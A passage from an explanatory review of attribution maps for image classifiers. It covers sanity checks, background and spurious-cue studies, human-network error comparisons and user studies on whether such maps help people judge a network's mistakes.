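| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

In the earlier study, human and network regions had agreed least on landscapes. Yet people recognised landscapes about as well from the Grad-CAM fragments as from the human ones, with no significant difference. Sand looks much the same all over a desert, so two regions that don't overlap at all can be equally good evidence. For objects, where position matters more, people made more errors with the Grad-CAM fragments, partly because these often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the top.

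The ResNet's results suggest that a mismatch can come from the attribution method. The network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from the parts people had drawn, but only six from the parts Grad-CAM had highlighted as important for that same network. A low overlap would therefore not have shown that the ResNet depended on the wrong part of the picture. However, the black mask also affected the result. People's gaze and drawings covered much the same parts of the image, but the gaze fragments were scattered blobs, and Müller and colleagues suspect that this is why the ResNet did so much worse with them. The ResNet recognised none of the rooms from any of the fragments, so a 5% region was sometimes too small for a comparison.

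People can also be wrong about which parts of an image are relevant. Müller and colleagues cite a study in which people ranked the pieces of a scene by importance, putting the main object first and leaving out the surroundings. Other people needed fewer pieces to recognise the scene when a network had chosen the pieces, because the network's choices included more of the context.

### Whether networks and people fail on the same images

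Researchers can also compare people with networks by their errors instead of their regions. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used existing data from people and networks that had sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. The distortions included blur, noise and low contrast. To make the comparison fair, they grouped the distortion conditions by how much each had lowered human accuracy and excluded those where people were only guessing.

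One of their measures, error consistency, captures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same images. Some agreement arises by chance, so the measure subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, the error consistency is 0.5.

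People agreed with each other more than almost any network agreed with them. A participant's mistake predicted another participant's answer better than it predicted any network's. Under mild distortions, vision transformers had the least human-like errors, even though they are usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear images. Under strong distortions, convolutional networks did worst, and their error consistency with people was close to zero for blur and noise. Networks that also learn from text were the most consistently similar to people, but no network matched the agreement between people.

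Xu and colleagues conclude that networks depend on visual features that people use less or not at all. That is plausible, but they did not measure which regions people or networks used, and different features can lie in the same region, like the texture and outline of an elephant's flank. Their data also include errors that a mismatch in regions could not explain. When people misclassified a mildly distorted picture, they often chose the same wrong label, and several networks agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. The same region of a picture can lead both a person and a network to one particular wrong answer.

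### What a mismatch is evidence of

A mismatch between an attribution map and a human region in a particular photograph is evidence about errors only after someone has counted how often the same network, with the same method and threshold, produces a mismatch when it is right. Ralekar and colleagues looked at both right and wrong answers but did not count mismatches, and Fel and colleagues measured agreement without separating the two groups. Kelly and colleagues did separate them, but they found a difference in the size of the pixel sets, not in whether the pixels lay where a person would look.

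The count is easy with ImageNet's bounding boxes, as long as it excludes answers that were scored as errors but correctly name another object in the photograph. It also requires many photographs. Even with 200 errors and 200 correct answers, mismatch rates of 70% and 60% differ by only about twice the standard error, which is barely enough to show that the ratio of the two rates is above 1.

Even a ratio of 3.5 describes the whole set of photographs and doesn't establish the cause of any one mistake. If a network labels a stingray "volcano" and its map highlights the shore, the shore is a more likely cause because the ratio is high and because a shore is poor evidence for a volcano. Confirming this still requires editing the shore in the photograph and running the network again.

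## When attribution maps mislead, and whether they help people

A count of mismatches is only as reliable as the maps it is based on. A map may highlight an ox because the ox has sharp edges, regardless of which regions the network used. Even a map that correctly shows the network used the ox may not help the reader tell when the network is wrong. Researchers have studied the first problem by altering networks and photographs, and the second by testing people.

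### Randomising the weights and the labels

Some attribution maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the sharp boundaries in a photograph without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) concluded that nobody can tell by looking whether a map depends on the network, and they proposed two tests to check.

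The first test computes a map for a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers and computes the map again for the same photograph. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explained this should change. Adebayo and colleagues did this to an Inception network in 17 stages, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working down until no learned weights remained.

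The second test randomises the labels. One network trains on the correct labels, and another of the same design trains on the same images with the labels shuffled. The network with shuffled labels can still reach 95% accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If both networks produce similar maps for a new image, the maps don't depend on how images relate to labels. The team ran this test on small networks that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

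| Method | Effect of randomisation on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none when the weights are random | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the previous two multiplied) | Almost none when the weights are random | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The signs change, but the object stays visible | Mixed |

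The mixed result is easy to miss when looking at the maps. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the integrated gradients map still showed the bird after the team randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the team ignored the signs of the map's values, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included them. Both methods in the last row multiply by the pixel's own value, so the photograph remains visible in the map whatever the network computes.

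This matters for Li and colleagues' explanation of the wolf and the ox. Their relevance propagation formula is nearly the same as gradient times input, so their saliency filter could pick up outlines that come from the photograph. Their comparison of VGG-16 with VGG-Face is somewhat reassuring, as it resembles a randomisation test.

Adebayo and colleagues also explain why a map can trace edges without any learning. They consider a network with a single filter, whose outputs it sets to zero where negative and then adds up. The gradient at a pixel is

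$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

where the $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the filter has just three weights, 3, −2 and 1. In an even area, all three positions are active or none is, so the gradient is 2 or 0. At an edge only some are active. If only the first is, the gradient is 3, and if only the last two are, it is −1. Edges therefore stand out, and they would do so with random weights too.

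### Two objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the map for an untrained network may highlight it, and the map for a trained network should. The two maps will then be alike even if the attribution method is good. Many ImageNet photographs, with one object in the middle, may have the same problem.

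They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image joined two small ImageNet pictures from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the first group, which included espresso. A ResNet-18 trained on this task was about 77% accurate. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both pictures. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. Yona and Greenfeld still think a map that ignores the network is useless, but they doubt the test is demanding enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

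Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that methods that do badly on randomisation tests can do well on masking tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation predicted the effect of blurring patches much better than the gradient did. Binder had helped to introduce relevance propagation, so he had a stake in the result. He and his colleagues give two reasons why the tests disagree.

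The first concerns noise. The tests often compare maps with the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and $C$ is 0.0009. If the covariance is 0.03, this factor is 0.75. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is 0.01. This low similarity counts as a strong response to the randomisation, so the noise does very well on the test. Binder and colleagues suspect that gradient maps pass partly because they are noisy.

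The second reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score in both cases. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, grass and water stayed unimportant and the outline of a fish stayed important. In a ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry information around each layer, randomising one layer left even the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones.

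The second argument applies best to the early stages of the test. It is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even after every layer had lost its trained weights. Given these objections, the test is useful for casting doubt on a method on a particular set of images, but not for ranking methods. Researchers still run it on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses the original procedure, which works from the deepest layers to the shallowest.

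### How maps respond to a new background

Changing the photograph instead of the network gives another check. Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, used ImageNet-9, a collection with nine broad classes in which the object stays the same while its background changes. They measured the share of a map that falls on the background:

$$V_C = \frac{\sum_i \phi_i\,(1 - m_i)}{\sum_i \phi_i}$$

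where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. If a map's values add up to 200 and 60 of that lies outside the object, the share is 30%.

A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 83.8% when the backgrounds came from random classes, but by only 2.5 points on average with fog, snow and similar disturbances in the background. The random-class result shows that the background clearly affected the network's answers. Yet among the photographs it classified correctly, the background's share of the attribution map stayed about the same whichever background was there. Selection could explain part of this, because photographs in which a new background misled the network are excluded from that group.

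In photographs with a completely black background, more than 30% of the attribution still fell on the black area, and replacing the black with noise or an average colour made little difference. Adhikari and colleagues blame the attribution methods. Some attribution to the background may be expected, since a coarse map extends past an object's edge and the object's outline is visible only because the background differs from it. Either way, a background share of 30% is poor evidence that a network used the scenery. Recomputing the map with the background blacked out would show how much of that share remains when there is no scenery to use.

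The maps did carry some information. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-9 lost more accuracy than the ordinary one when backgrounds changed, and the share of its attribution on the background was higher (over 60%, compared with under 40%). The share was also similar for small objects (less than 20% of the image) and larger ones (30% to 50%), whereas random attribution would have put over 80% on the background for the small objects and 50% to 70% for the larger ones.

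Adhikari and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers, which is necessary given the base-rate argument. The background's share was about 20% higher for errors than for correct answers on ImageNet-9, and about 10% higher on a second collection, where they had only disturbed the original backgrounds. The larger figure is partly due to ImageNet-9's design, because a background taken from another class can lead the network to predict that class.

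Their opening example shows how a map can mislead about a single error. For a photograph of a sofa, the ResNet-50's predictions described the surroundings, such as "lakeside", but Grad-CAM's map for the top prediction highlighted the sofa. A reader who trusted the map would conclude that the network had misread the sofa and would not think to test the view behind it.

### Cues that nobody suspects

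The best-known successes of attribution maps involve a cue that someone already had in mind, such as the snow behind a wolf. An engineer who receives a finished network may not know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who has to check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, without having been told that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

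To imitate this, the team added an artificial cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and the images were X-rays of hands and knees or photographs of dogs. They then confirmed that the network had learned the cue by adding it to images of other classes:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{c}(x + \text{cue}) = j \,\big|\, \hat{c}(x) \neq j\big)$$

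where $j$ is the class that had the cue in training. If adding the tag switches 90 of 100 X-rays to class $j$, the score is 0.90. The team called a network spurious above 0.85 and normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class. Having both kinds of network allowed three comparisons.

| What the comparison tests | Maps compared |
|---|---|
| Finding a cue the analyst knows about | Spurious network on images with the cue, against the cue's true position |
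| Noticing a problem without knowing the cue | Spurious and normal networks, both on images without the cue |
| Raising a false alarm | Normal and spurious networks, both on images with the cue |

The attribution methods found the tag and the stripes when the analyst knew about them, but did worse with the blur. When the analyst didn't know the cue and had only ordinary images, none of the methods reliably exposed the problem. The maps also highlighted a cue that a normal network wasn't using. A tag's sharp edges may be enough to make it prominent in some maps.

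The second comparison is closest to explaining an unexpected error. In Bacha and George's experiment, the network called sheep cows because a red square was missing from the test photograph, so no map of that photograph could have shown the square. Someone searching for an unknown cue first needs an image that contains it.

Adebayo and colleagues then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw attribution maps, others saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The team warned half of the groups about possible spurious cues. Without the warning, no explanation helped people detect the problem. With the warning, only concept activation, which doesn't produce an attribution map, helped, and only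 for visible cues. It measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has defined with examples.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task, and argues that some of them may detect unknown cues after all. For people who already suspect a cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the map for an image that contains it, with the class it would favour as the target. For the sofa, that would mean a map for "lakeside" on a photograph that includes the lake.

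### Faithful maps that look wrong

Asking people whether a map looks right would make these problems worse. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network trained to find tumours in X-rays. Every training image with a tumour happens to have a small cross at the bottom, so the network learns to detect the cross. A faithful map highlights the cross, but a user who expects to see the tumour calls it a bad map. Choosing attribution methods by such judgements is circular, because the user needed the map to find out whether the network behaves as expected.

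Attribution maps can be tested on images made so that the relevant region is known in advance. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Backgrounds for all six classes came from the same pool, so they couldn't help a network tell the classes apart. The networks were about 99% accurate on new backgrounds. Any attribution on the background is therefore an error in the map, whereas with ordinary photographs it is rarely certain that the map is wrong.

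The dataset also revealed weaknesses in the automatic scores that researchers use in place of human judges. A popular score, Average Drop, multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how far the network's confidence falls. A map with a value of 1 everywhere gets a perfect score, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Combining Average Drop with a penalty for large maps helps, but a map with a value of 0.5 almost everywhere still did about as well as genuine maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The team's replacement combines that penalty, a check on the map's stability, and a test that removes pixels in order of importance. It gave low scores to all the meaningless maps they tried. On the synthetic images, it also agreed best with the true position of the shapes, while Average Drop agreed least.

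The known answer is only approximate. The team measured each map's agreement with the whole shape by cosine similarity, but a network may need only a corner to tell a triangle from a circle. Suppose a shape has 100 pixels. A map that evenly marks 25 of them scores 0.5, although it may be perfectly faithful. A map that evenly marks the whole shape and 300 background pixels also scores 0.5 but is wrong. The networks also made hardly any mistakes, and nobody knows in advance which pixels a mistake should depend on, so the dataset can show that a method works for correct answers but not for mistakes.

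### Predicting what a network will recognise

If a faithful map helps people understand a network, it should make them better at predicting the network's answers. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. The network, a VGG-16, listed which of 20 classes of object it found in a photograph. For half of the 14 photographs, participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat, and for the other half, whether it would detect a horse.

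Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six in which it had correctly found the animal, three in which it had missed it and three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw relevance propagation maps for these examples, but not for the photograph they had to predict. The team separately varied whether participants saw the network's class scores.

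Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a small gain. The network was right on only six of the 14 photographs, so even someone who always predicted a mistake would have scored 57%. Participants expected the network to be right 67% of the time. The class scores made no significant difference, and neither maps nor scores changed how confident people felt.

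They were therefore much better at predicting its successes.

| What the network did | Correct predictions, all participants | Correct predictions, with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 79.4% | not given |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 46.9% | 49.2% |
| Missed the animal | 36.7% | 43.8% |

Since the groups were the same size, people without maps must have predicted only about 30% of the missed animals. The maps may have helped most with these images, although Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that the study wasn't designed to compare the three outcomes. Even with maps, people predicted the network's errors no better than chance.

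The participants' answers suggest why. When they listed what the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or a tail, compared with 55% for people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or colour. A map can't highlight poor contrast or bad lighting, so it may draw attention away from them. When the network missed an animal, the map was usually almost blank, which showed that there was little evidence but not what was missing.

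### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave people a more practical task. Each participant saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw an attribution map, from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. Others saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, which are the training images of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to it.

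Another group saw a map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a photograph, without using the ResNet-34. If this map helps people as much as Grad-CAM does, they may be benefiting from seeing an object highlighted rather than from an explanation.

The 320 participants, recruited online, each judged 30 photographs, drawn either from all of ImageNet or only from its dog breeds. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the network fail.

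| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest neighbours were significantly better than Grad-CAM, and the three kinds of map were about equal. Grad-CAM tended to highlight the main object whether the label was right or wrong. The neighbours could show how the photograph differed from the predicted class. For example, when the network called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", they showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

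On dogs, nothing beat showing the confidence alone, and both the neighbours and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly less accurate. Two breeds can look almost the same to a non-expert, so similar pictures make a wrong label more convincing. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a participant who rejected every one would have scored about 67%, higher than any group shown dogs.

The results look better for maps when the adversarial images are left out and each type of photograph is weighted by how common it is. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people with maps reached up to 88.8%. People shown the map of the conspicuous object also beat the program, so the gain didn't depend on the map explaining the network. On dogs, people with maps did worse than the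 program (81.1%), while those with nearest neighbours reached 82.9%.

Eleven machine learning researchers then did the ImageNet task. The six shown nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five shown Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. The groups were tiny, but even for experts, the maps evidently didn't help more than nearest neighbours did.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps that overlap more with the ImageNet box help people more. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between overlap and correct decisions was 0.22. In the other cases, the correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07 for every measure of overlap they tried. A method chosen because its maps fit the box is therefore hardly more likely to help. Passing the randomisation test does not guarantee useful maps either. The plain gradient passes, but its maps were so noisy in a pilot study that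 the researchers dropped it.

*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), a more recent medical study, fits this pattern. People judged whether a program had correctly aligned a flat image with a three-dimensional scan. They were right 54.7% of the time unaided and 68.1% of the time with an AI's verdict and an explanation. Part of this gain came from the verdict itself, since people who saw it without an explanation also improved. Participants did well when the AI was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. They also reported more trust in the AI when it came with explanations, which is a concern if they were missing its errors.

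*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether gradient maps gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) compared maps from 16 methods with what people expected a detector of artificial images to use. Satisfaction and agreement with expectations are worth knowing, but neither replaces a count of correct decisions. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants were right less often without maps than with them, but felt just as confident.

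### Safeguards

Using more than one attribution method guards against relying on a map that reflects one method's assumptions. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so some disagreement between methods is unavoidable. They also cite attacks that change a map drastically while hardly affecting the prediction. The methods should have different weaknesses, which rules out pairing guided backpropagation with Guided Grad-CAM, because they would agree about the edges of the ox whatever the network had learned. Grad-CAM and a method based on masking are a better pair. If they highlight different regions, the diagnosis has to wait until the classifier has been tested on an edited photograph. Reporting the baseline and other choices behind each map also helps, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this.

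A randomisation check guards against a map that depicts only the photograph. It is most informative on photographs with several objects, for the reason Yona and Greenfeld give. The comparison should keep the signs of the attributions. It is also useful to compare the attribution map with one from an edge detector or a program that finds conspicuous objects. If that map highlights the ox just as clearly, the attribution map's outline of the ox is no evidence about the network. Because pure noise passes the randomisation check, the attribution map should also pass a masking test.

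Comparing the maps for mistakes with those for correct predictions helps prevent false alarms, such as blaming a hospital tag for the errors when the maps highlight it just as often in correct predictions. Without a similar comparison, a reader may think that a Grad-CAM map centred on the bird in the "lorikeet" photograph supports the label, even though the maps for correct and incorrect labels look alike.

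Images should be chosen by a rule set before anyone has seen the maps, which guards against drawing conclusions from a few striking examples. Nobody can look at every map, but Alqaraawi and colleagues found very little research on which ones a person should look at. They picked examples by similarity to the photograph in question and fixed the number of successes and failures. Nguyen and colleagues sorted photographs by whether the label was right and how confident the network was, then drew 50 at random from each group.

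Results from equal-sized groups need to be weighted by how common each group is before they can describe ordinary use. Photographs that the classifier labelled correctly with high confidence make up 71% of the dog photographs but only a sixth of the unaltered ones in Nguyen and colleagues' study. As an invented example, suppose readers judged 95% of those photographs correctly and 60% of the rest. They would average 66% over the equal groups but 85% in ordinary use.
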